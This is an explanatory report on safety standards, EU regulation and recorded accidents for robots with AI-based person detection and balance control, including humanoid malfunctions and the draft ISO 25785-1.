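TR 5469 is a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified to it as it can to ISO 13849-1. A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to set the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, Part 1 will contain requirements on processes, methods and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is to give guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems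 — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and in June NVIDIA still described the specification as upcoming.

### What it would take to rate a person detector

A safety laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, without having to recognise a person. Its maker can therefore test it with a dark cylinder of a set diameter and calculate how often the hardware will fail. A camera with a neural network has to distinguish a person from the background, and it may overlook someone in a grey jacket kneeling behind a pallet even when its hardware works perfectly. This is a functional insufficiency, which performance levels calculated from component failures do not account for.

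To make a credible case for such a detector, its maker would need to:

- specify the postures, clothing, distances, lighting and degree of concealment in which it must detect a person;
- collect training data that cover these conditions, and separate test data that the developers do not use for tuning;
- measure how often it misses a whole approach, from the moment the person comes into range until it is too late to stop;
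- detect when the camera image no longer meets the specified conditions, and fall back to a safe state;
- run the software on hardware with a suitable failure rate.

A network's accuracy on single images is a poor guide to how often it will miss a person's whole approach, because its misses are not independent. The kneeling worker in the grey jacket, for example, looks much the same in every frame. If a network missed a person in one frame out of ten and the misses were independent, it would miss ten frames in a row only once in 10 billion approaches. But if one approach in 10,000 involves a person whom the network cannot recognise at all, it will miss that person at any frame rate. At the bench, where the worker reaches in once a minute, it would miss the worker about once every 170 hours.

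At the bench, with 60 approaches an hour, the detector could miss only one approach in 60 million and stay within the PL d limit of one failure per million hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 180 million independent test approaches without a miss. For a robot that meets one person an hour, it would take 3 million. Repeated walks by the same ten employees through the same hall would not count as independent.

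Adding a second sensor that works on a different principle makes safety less dependent on the network. At the bench, a laser scanner could guard the space close to the arm while the network slows the arm earlier. If the network missed the worker, the scanner would still stop the arm, provided that the integrator had calculated the scanner's detection distance for an arm moving at full speed. This is less effective for a humanoid. In the earlier example, the robot had to detect a person 2.69 m away to have time to sit down. If the network misses the person at that distance and a scanner detects them at one metre, the robot may halt in time but will still be standing, close enough to fall on them.

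### NVIDIA Halos and its use in Digit

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026. It combines a computer module (IGX Thor), a safety operating system (Halos Core), sensor connections and example applications. NVIDIA says the module contains a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power and clock that is physically isolated from the main processors and capable of SIL 3. This rating covers the hardware and how engineers developed it, not how well a neural network running on the module recognises people.

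One of the example applications, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, uses cameras mounted around the site. NVIDIA illustrates it with a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The blueprint works in four steps:

1. AI software tracks people and vehicles across the cameras.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
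3. Another program combines the detections from different cameras, and discards those that arrive late or fall below a confidence threshold.
4. Decision logic on the safety island switches off the forklift's own safety sensing while it is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, and switches it back on when someone enters.

If the lights dim or steam covers a camera, the forklift returns to its own sensors. This is a sensible fallback for conditions the monitor can recognise, but an image can look normal even when a stack of boxes hides a worker. While the forklift's sensors are off, they cannot protect a person the AI misses, so the AI is performing a safety function at level A1. A high confidence threshold avoids needless stops but makes the system more likely to discard a correct detection. Developers can adjust this logic, so each installation needs its own assessment.

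Agility is the first company to use parts of Halos in a humanoid. It is building IGX Thor and Halos Core into its own system for detecting people around Digit. NVIDIA's announcements contain several statements about testing and certification, which describe quite different stages:

| Item | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core | TÜV SÜD had inspected them against ISO 26262, the standard for cars |
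| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting their readiness for certification |
| Forklift example | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
| Digit's person detection | Agility was integrating the parts, with final certification still to come |

NVIDIA (2026) released Halos Core for the robotics module only as early access. Neither announcement gives a missed-detection rate for Digit or NVIDIA's software.

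NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, where Agility plans to have Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity checked against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory. But the laboratory checks how customers have integrated NVIDIA's own products, and its certificate is only a step toward certification by an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions. Buyers should ask for the outside body's certificate and check whether it covers the detection of people or only the computer that runs the detection software.

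### What European law requires

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists products that must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state. The list includes two kinds of product that use machine learning. One is a separately sold safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other is a machine with such a system built in, in which case the notified body assesses only that system.

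The manufacturer can have a notified body examine a specimen of the design, approve its full quality system or check each unit. Conventional devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, are on a more lenient list, and their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Industrial robots are on neither list, so a manufacturer can do its own assessment of an arm with a learned policy as long as the policy does not ensure a safety function.

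A humanoid's balance policy is a harder case. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure. If the manufacturer relies on the policy to keep the robot upright during a protective stop, the policy seems to meet that definition. If its behaviour also counts as self-evolving, a notified body may have to assess it.

#### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", although this term helps determine whether a machine needs an outside assessment. Most neural networks in machines stop learning before delivery. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that classification under the law depends on a system's capability, so a network trained beforehand could still count as self-evolving. Intertek's shorter summary, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, applies the term to pre-trained models that adapt their behaviour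 during operation.

The wording could also be read more narrowly, as covering only systems that keep changing, because manufacturers must assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market. Intertek's reading, however, would cover the opaque person detectors for which an outside check seems most useful.

The European Commission has not settled whether a frozen person detector must be assessed by a notified body. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's official guide was only partly published in November 2026, and its editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions in October. The guide will not be legally binding, but until it is published in full, a manufacturer that skips the notified body for such a detector takes a legal risk.

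For control systems that do evolve, the European Union sets three further requirements:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must keep them available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

An obvious way for an arm to meet the first requirement is to have a separate controller enforce safety planes and speed limits. The machine must not change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.

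#### How the AI Act applies after the 2026 changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply directly. The Act would otherwise have imposed its own detailed requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

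| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The changes to the AI Act enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Its high-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

Notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety functions under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements alone for about a year and a half. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace safety in Europe, notes that the Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. Until it does, manufacturers may use standards listed under the AI Act.

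The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether AI is high-risk under the AI Act. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law also requires a third-party assessment. The amended definition of a safety component includes AI whose failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is only automation. A walking policy could meet that definition and still not be high-risk, because the law doesn't require a third-party assessment of it.

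### When an update needs a new assessment

A robot maker can send a retrained policy to a thousand robots overnight. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial, whether physical or digital, if it meets three conditions:

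1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The condition on stability could matter a great deal for humanoids. For example, a warehouse operator might retrain a walking policy to move faster, find that the robot falls more often, and have to add an overhead gantry. If the manufacturer had not planned for this, the operator would probably legally become the manufacturer.

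| Update | Probable consequence |
|---|---|
| The maker improves an arm's picking policy, and the monitored limits stay the same | Review the risk assessment and repeat contact measurements where the path changes |
| The operator retrains a humanoid's walking policy, and the robot needs new protection against falls | Substantial modification, with a new conformity assessment |
| The maker retrains a person detector whose design a notified body has examined | Inform the body, which must approve changes that may affect conformity |
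| A detector keeps learning at work | Prove in advance that it will stay within set limits, or turn the learning off |

An update planned by the manufacturer is not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer remains responsible for conformity and has to check that its earlier evidence still holds. With ordinary safety software, developers can often trace a change to a few modules and repeat only the affected tests. Retraining can alter every weight in a network. A detector that has learned to recognise people in rain jackets may have become worse at recognising people who are kneeling, so the manufacturer has to repeat the whole test. If it tunes each version until it passes on the same test images, those images in effect become training data, and passing is no longer good evidence that the detector will work on new images.

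Continuous learning makes this worse. The introduction to TR 5469 warns that it undermines earlier verification, because the system's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. It is simpler to freeze the network during operation, collect difficult cases, and release a new version only after testing it.

The Regulation also requires records that could help an investigator find out which version of a detector was running when it missed someone. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and the log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. The logging requirement covers safety software, so a maker that treats its walking policy as ordinary motion software should also keep the policy's old weights. Without them, it may be impossible to reproduce a fall.

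## Recorded accidents and malfunctions

Few accident records contain enough detail to show whether software was at fault. American researchers have counted the deaths and injuries involving industrial robots, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance. The evidence on humanoids comes mostly from videos, press reports and one lawsuit.

### Deaths and injuries with industrial robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot". Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace safety. Two later studies searched injury records in a similar way. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) used reports that employers had sent to OSHA, and *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation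 Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims.

| Data | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the United States (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Severe accidents reported to OSHA (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Compensation claims in Ohio (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64, with 75 unclear |

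In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The accounts of 17 of these maintenance deaths describe the task, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These tasks are dangerous because the robot has often only paused and will start moving again when someone removes the obstruction.

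None of the three studies counts software faults, so nobody can calculate their share from these figures. The category "moving under its own power" includes arms that followed their program correctly as well as arms with a bug. The number of people inside a guarded area is also uncertain. Layne found a cell, cage or curtain mentioned in only ten accounts, and treats such counts as minimums because many accounts are short.

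The Ohio claims have similar gaps. The robot was powered in 522 cases and unpowered in 202, and the reviewers could not tell in the other 352. In more than half of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. About a fifth of the claims were for strains, for example from lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for slips, trips and falls, so a "robot-related" injury does not always involve a moving robot.

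Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but their category is probably much broader than ISO's, so this share may not mean that force-limited arms cause most injuries. The claims go back to 2001, long before ISO published its specification for collaborative robots, and the reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences.

The number of claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years, and the researchers suggest that safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, but they lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate injury rates. The number of deaths hardly changed. Layne counted between seven and nine in each five-year period from 1998 to 2017.

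Other countries' figures are hard to compare with these. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

### Two deaths inside a robot cell

Official investigations of single accidents are more informative. One concerns a die-casting plant where a hydraulic robot took parts out of the casting machine and passed them to a trimmer. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* gives some of the background to this accident, which happened in 1984:

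1. The operator, who had 15 years of experience in die casting, took a one-week course in robotics three weeks before the accident.
2. The operator entered the robot's cell without shutting down or locking out the power.
3. The robot moved, and its rear end trapped the operator against a fixed steel pole.

According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole. The investigators also thought the barrier was probably better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry.

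The CDC, the US public health agency, described a death that NIOSH investigated as the first documented robot death in the country. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts in a car plant struck and killed a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found the body for another 30 minutes. NIOSH apparently had no record of the 1979 death when it investigated the later one.

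OSHA described a more recent case in a December 2016 news release. A robot at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Alabama, stopped and halted the assembly line. Four workers entered the robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed one of them, a 20-year-old woman. OSHA found that the company had let employees enter without shutting down the machine and securing its energy supply, and had failed to provide safety locks. It proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against the company and two staffing agencies.

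Neither account mentions a software fault. A robot that resumes correctly after someone clears a sensor is just as dangerous to a person in its path as one with a bug. Locking out the power protects against both. A restart interlock with a manual reset outside the cell would also help, as long as whoever presses the button can see that the cell is empty.

Mobile robots can restart unexpectedly too. In Washington State, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker.

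### The Unitree H1 in May 2025

In early May 2025, a video spread online of a humanoid flailing beside two men. The robot resembled the H1, a 180 cm, 47 kg model made by the Chinese company Unitree. Schmidbauer (2025), in *Humanoid robot goes on 'attack' in chilling viral video*, describes it hanging dormant from a crane-like frame while the men talked nearby. It then began to swing its limbs and appeared to knock a computer monitor to the floor. heise's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was injured and that the factory is unknown. TechSpot calls the video undated, so the event may have happened earlier.

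Accounts differ on how it ended:

- According to heise, an engineer repositioned the frame and switched the robot off.
- Boing Boing's *Humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025) says that a worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air.
- OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents reported in the news, says that only a complete power shutdown ended it. An AI system wrote that summary.

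The cause is also uncertain. New Atlas's *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces the best-known explanation to a YouTube channel, which suggested that the tether at the robot's head had disturbed its balance. Unitree had not answered the outlet's questions when the article appeared. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* gives much the same explanation but attributes it to unnamed engineers and experts. heise considers a coding error likely.

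#### How a correction can keep growing

If the tether caused the thrashing, it may have done so through a feedback loop. This is an inference from how balance control works.

Suppose a robot's software measures a lean of 2° and, at each step, adds half the measured lean to a joint's target angle. If the robot is on the ground and each degree of joint movement removes a degree of lean, the first correction is 1°, which leaves 1° of lean, the next is 0.5°, and so on, until the joint has moved 2° in total and the robot is upright.

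Now suppose a tether holds the body at the same lean whatever the joints do. The measured lean e never shrinks, so after n steps the accumulated correction is

u = 0.5 × e × n.

With e = 2° and 50 steps a second, the target moves 50° in one second. The software makes the same small correction at each step, and the corrections add up because none of them works.

A controller that responded only to the robot's current lean would hold a constant correction. The correction can grow if the controller has some memory of what it did before, as many learned policies do because they take their previous output as an input. It can also grow through the body's movement. If swinging arms make a suspended robot sway, its sensors measure a larger tilt and the next correction is larger.

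TechSpot describes the robot walking forward as it flailed, so its feet were probably touching the floor. If it stopped once it hung freely, as Boing Boing reports, a pull from the tether explains the flailing better than a lack of ground contact does. But if an engineer cut the power at about the same moment, we can infer little about the cause from how the robot stopped.

### The H1 with its feet off the ground

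A video posted in July 2025 shows a second H1 thrashing about. The robot, which staff called DeREK, belonged to REK, a company that stages robot fights. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the robot was hanging from a crane and that the whole apparatus crashed to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians.

In this case a handler, Cix Liv of REK, gave a cause: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". That fits the earlier explanation of how a walking policy can fail while the robot hangs from a gantry. Liv's statement is better evidence than outsiders' guesses about the May video, though it doesn't show what the policy calculated. Nobody had independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make it go viral to help pay for repairs.

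The robot's software could prevent this mistake by starting the policy only after sensors in the feet measure most of the robot's weight, say 400 N of the H1's 460 N. It would also need a safe response if the feet later lost contact with the ground, for example because technicians lifted the robot while the policy was running.

The H1's strength makes such precautions worthwhile. New Atlas reports a joint torque of 360 Nm, which could produce a force of 450 N at the end of a 0.8 m leg. This is more than twice the 220 N clamping limit for a person's thigh.

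OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects Chinese reports from late December 2025 that another Unitree robot, a G1, kicked an engineer while imitating human movements. The entry calls the kick a malfunction, but if the robot was copying a person's kick, its motion software may have worked as intended. In either case, the engineer was standing within reach of its legs.

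### The Beijing events of August 2026

The public saw many more robots at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which had 2,056 robots and 1,301 matches over five days (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026, *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*).

Some failures happened during preparations. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies one robot as an H1 that veered off course at high speed. Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* (2026) describes a robot that overshot its stopping zone, hit a barrier and buckled at the waist. Wells (2026), in *Robot Crashes Into Electrical Box in Viral Video*, describes two separate crash videos, one of a collision with an electrical box and the other with a wall. It matters which robot veered off course and which failed to stop, because the two failures could have different causes. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions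 and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) also mentions erratic thrashing, but it is another AI-generated summary and gives no specific cause.

The failures at the Games themselves are better documented. In the 100-metre final on 26 August, Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from a Beijing robotics centre, won in 8.64 seconds. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that several runners, including the winner, hit a padded barrier after the finish. Some gave off sparks, and staff used fire extinguishers on robots lying on the ground. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that the robots could not brake and that others collapsed as the starting pistol fired. Tang Jian, the Beijing centre's chief technology officer, told Yicai that motion control becomes extremely difficult at very high speeds, but did not give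 a cause for any particular crash.

The winner averaged 11.6 m/s. At that speed, a robot with the dimensions used in earlier sections would have a capture point about 3.3 m ahead of its centre of mass, too far to reach with one step, so it would have to brake over many steps. Decelerating at a steady 3 m/s², it would need about 22 m to stop. A 66 kg robot would also carry about 4,400 J of kinetic energy, roughly eight times the energy released when it falls from standing.

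In the weightlifting event, a robot lost its balance during a lift and fell into the judges' table. Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026), which is based on footage, says there were no reports of serious injuries. The robot may have been unable to balance the weight, which would be a functional insufficiency. The judges were sitting too close to a machine that could fall.

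### Which safeguards could have helped

The table applies four safeguards to these cases. The entries are inferences from the published descriptions.

| Safeguard | H1, May 2025 | H1, July 2025 | Beijing sprints | Beijing weightlifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Would have slowed the limbs | Would have slowed the limbs | Would have defeated the purpose of the race | Could not have slowed the fall |
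| Monitored standstill | Could have cut power at the first movement, if the robot was meant to be idle | No help, since the team had started the policy | No help | No help |
| Exclusion zone | Would have kept the men out of reach | Would have had to cover the falling crane too | The padded barrier served this purpose | Would have kept the judges out of the fall zone |
| Emergency stop | Could have ended the thrashing | Could have ended it, perhaps before the crane fell | Robot would have tumbled on | Would not have prevented the fall |

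An emergency stop is unusually safe for a robot that hangs from a frame, because the frame holds it up when the power goes off. Cutting power would be much less useful for a sprinting robot. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot sliding along the track at 11.6 m/s would travel nearly 14 m before stopping.

The reports establish little about the safeguards these robots had. heise says that an engineer switched off the H1 in the May video, but does not say whether it had a rated emergency stop. The accounts of the two H1 cases also do not mention an independent speed monitor or monitored standstill. AP clearly documents the barrier at the racetrack, which stopped robots that could not stop on their own.

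### The lawsuit against Figure

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California. According to CNBC, he said he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

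The complaint describes impact tests with forces twenty times the pain threshold. If that threshold was the 130 N limit for the skull, the force would have been about 2,600 N. The multiple is hard to interpret without the robot's speed, the point of contact and the measuring method.

In his complaint, Gruendel also accuses Figure of gutting a safety plan after showing it to investors, and of dismissing him in September 2025, days after his most direct written warnings. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance, called the allegations "falsehoods" and said it would discredit them in court. The complaint is one party's account, and a lawsuit over a dismissal may never establish whether the robots were safe.

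### Who has to report an incident

Since January 2015, OSHA has required employers to report any work-related amputation, inpatient hospitalisation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They must report a death within eight hours. These rules do not cover a robot that moves uncontrollably but injures no one. They also exclude most lesser injuries, and 85 percent of the Ohio claims involved only medical care or at most seven days off work.

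Even reportable injuries are hard to trace to a cause. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* explains that robot-related injuries had no standard codes and that injury databases lacked details of how incidents happened. Sanders and colleagues want employers to write more structured and detailed reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. For a software fault, an investigator would also need the software version, the operating mode and the safety controller's log.

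The European Commission still has to write rules on reporting serious incidents with AI in machinery, which must apply by August 2028. Until then, much of the public evidence on humanoid malfunctions will probably keep coming from videos and the press, which over-represent dramatic movements caught on camera. According to heise, malfunctions during development usually stay out of public view. Press reports can also overstate weak evidence. For example, New Atlas could not verify a February 2025 video that seemed to show a humanoid threatening a festival crowd, but heise described the incident as fact.

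The number of operating hours is missing too. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but this does not show how long customers used them. Suppose, for illustration, that these robots had four dangerous malfunctions that year, counting the festival video and the cases from May, July and December:

| Average use per robot | Total hours | Incidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 55,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
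| 1,000 hours | 5.5 million | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first rate is about 73 times the upper limit of the band for PL d, while the second would fall within that band. The true rate could be higher than either, because nobody knows how many incidents went unfilmed or unreported.

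## The draft standard for balancing robots and what makers do until it is finished

When two Unitree H1 humanoids thrashed about in 2025, no published safety standard dealt with industrial robots that fall over without power. ISO is writing the first one, ISO 25785-1, on a schedule that runs to mid-2028. Until then, makers must base their safety case on older standards, their own tests and, in many workplaces, a fence around the robot.

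### What the draft covers

ISO limits the draft standard to robots with "actively controlled stability", its term for balancing robots. Such robots can have any number of legs, wheels or arms, which is probably why the title does not contain the word "humanoid". Some humanoids stand on a wide wheeled base and stay upright when switched off, while a four-legged robot without arms may collapse. The word is also hard to define. Oitzman (2025) reports in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that the classification of humanoids was one of the most heavily debated parts of the IEEE group's work.

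The table applies the published scope to some examples.

| Robot | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged humanoid that finds its own way around a warehouse | Yes | It needs active control to stay up |
| Robot that balances on two wheels in a factory | Yes | It falls without power, even though it has wheels |
| Humanoid torso on a wide wheeled base | No | It stands without power |
| Humanoid that an operator always steers by remote control | No | A person alone controls its speed and direction |
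| Humanoid that serves customers in a shop | No | The public is present |
| Powered exoskeleton | No | A person wears it |

The exclusion of remote-controlled robots is a little odd, because an operator with a joystick may choose the speed and direction while the robot's own software still places its feet. Such a robot can fall just as hard as one that steers itself. The exclusion applies only if the operator has sole control of the robot's travel, so a robot that finds its own way and needs an operator only when it gets stuck seems to stay in scope.

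ISO's draft standard also does not cover some hazards of robots that are otherwise within its scope, including hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal. For example, a humanoid in a cold store could slip on ice, and its maker would have to address that hazard without help from the standard.

Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot. ISO intends to develop a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into applications. Much of the protection depends on the integrator. A maker might prove that its robot can sit down within a second on dry concrete, but the integrator has to keep the floor dry and lay out the aisles so that the robot detects people early enough. With ISO 10218, the part on integration came five years after the part on robots. A similar delay here would leave integrators without specific rules until 2033.

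### Who is writing it and how far they have got

A working group of ISO's robotics committee is drafting the text. Werner reports in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that 40 to 50 experts attended one of its meetings, in Barcelona. BSI's *Robotics — Part 1*, the British standards body's copy of the original proposal, does not name the country or company behind it, but American robot makers are prominent in the work. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) lists the leaders of the US delegation as Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, Carole Franklin of the trade body A3, and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, who is also project leader.

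Agility therefore has some influence over rules that its own product must meet. This is normal in standards work, because few people outside the manufacturers know these machines well. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, openly describes how members benefit from seeing early where regulation is heading and being able to help shape the standard.

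Novanta says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. A working draft already existed by then, since ISS's *Robotics — Part 1*, the Serbian standards institute's project entry, lists a comment period on one that closed on 21 June 2025. In January 2026, CEN opened a parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for comment, which is the latest stage on record. The standard still has to go through a comment period and vote across all of ISO, and then final approval.

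Mid-2028 looks optimistic for ISO 25785-1. ISO's revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, went to its main twelve-week vote in August 2024 and was still unpublished in September 2026, 22 months after voting closed. With the same delay, ISO 25785-1 could appear in July 2028 only if its own vote had ended by September 2026. That is hardly possible, because the text was still in committee in June. Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE study group, told Oitzman in September 2025 that standards for humanoids would take another 18 to 36 months. The later end of that range, September 2028, now seems more realistic than the earlier one.

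European makers may have to wait longer for the standard's legal benefit, a presumption of conformity. The European Commission listed ISO 10218:2025 as a harmonised standard nineteen months after it was published. If ISO 25785-1 took as long, makers could not rely on that presumption for falls until early 2030, about three years after the new Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

### What is publicly known of its content

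ISO has not published the draft's requirements, including any limits on how often a robot may fall, how quickly it must reach a safe state or how far away people must stay. The draft's scope covers all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended, and specified kinds of misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A fall onto a worker is a significant hazard, so the final text should cover it.

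Novanta adds that the group is developing basic principles from scratch because no earlier standard exists for these robots. Small subgroups write and revise the text between the main meetings, which last several days.

Accounts by outsiders are less reliable. Werner describes the initiative as covering risks to people in workplaces and public settings, although ISO's scope excludes public places. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market analysis, gives the standard's number incorrectly as ISO 25875. A buyer should be wary of any supplier that claims to meet the draft's detailed requirements, since these can still change.

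### What the experts disagree about

According to Novanta, one of the group's central problems is how to avoid overly prescriptive rules. The group wants to define the safety outcome and let manufacturers decide how to achieve it, because AI-based control is changing quickly. For example, a rule might require that a robot not injure anyone nearby if it loses power, rather than that it sit down within one second. A manufacturer could meet that requirement with an air bag, a crouching posture or a different base.

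Such a rule works only if someone can measure the outcome, and there is no agreed test for balance. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects that the revision of ISO 13482 sets no limits and has no test methods or means of enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee is writing about robots in homes, but the problem would be the same in a warehouse. A maker that had run ten tests could claim that its robot falls safely, just as a maker that had run ten thousand could.

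It is harder to decide whether a controlled fall can ever count as a safe response. Prather and Keller's scale of fault behaviour gives credit to a robot that curls up as it falls, but the usual rule that a stop must not create new hazards, read strictly, would forbid any fall within reach of a person. Digit's powered stop avoids this conflict only while its leg motors work. A sensible compromise might be to allow a controlled fall only where another safety function keeps people out of the fall zone.

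Experts also differ on whether a certificate should cover the robot or each use of it. Robert Gruendel, who later sued Figure, argued for certifying each use when he ran the company's safety centre. In heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, he says that testing a device that detects people to a standard for office equipment is not enough "if it is used in a harsh industrial environment or outdoors". Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a French buyers' guide, likewise explains that the same humanoid may come under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or as a service robot.

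Approving every application separately would be slow and expensive for a company that wants to sell the same robot to hundreds of sites. ISO's two-part structure would divide the work between maker and integrator, as it does for arms. But until Part 2 exists, buyers could easily put too much confidence in a certificate for the robot.

Finally, early rules might hold back better designs. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, wants American policy to rely on voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks instead of binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique points out that this would also serve Agility's commercial interests. The French workplace safety institute INRS is more concerned about delay. In its *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), Jean-Christophe Blaise writes that the safety of autonomous mobile machines still depends heavily on workplace measures, and wants the technical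 gaps closed as quickly as possible.

Oitzman expects the wait for standards to reduce the pressure to rush humanoids to market and give developers more time. This assumes that companies wait, but Agility unveiled a robot for work without barriers about two years before the standard is due.

### What the service robot standard would add

The revision of ISO 13482 is much closer to publication. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The standard does not cover industrial robots, but the draft that went to the vote, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope. A humanoid that unloads pallets in a closed warehouse and also restocks shelves among shoppers would probably have to meet both ISO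 13482 and, eventually, ISO 25785-1.

The draft has separate clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. It puts stability control in the chapter on safety-related control systems, alongside stopping, speed and force, which supports the view that balance is a safety function when a fall could hurt someone. But the stability control clause is short, since three others start on the same page, and it can hardly contain a full method for proving that a biped will stay up.

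Another clause deals with autonomous decisions and actions, which could cover a robot that misreads a scene and moves unexpectedly. Lee's criticism seems slightly too broad. The draft has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, and other annexes give examples of how to evaluate braking distance and robots that board lifts, although no annex is about falling.

### China's standards

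China is moving faster. In February 2026 it released its first national framework for humanoid standards, which covers the robots' whole life cycle, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that by August the industry ministry had proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028.

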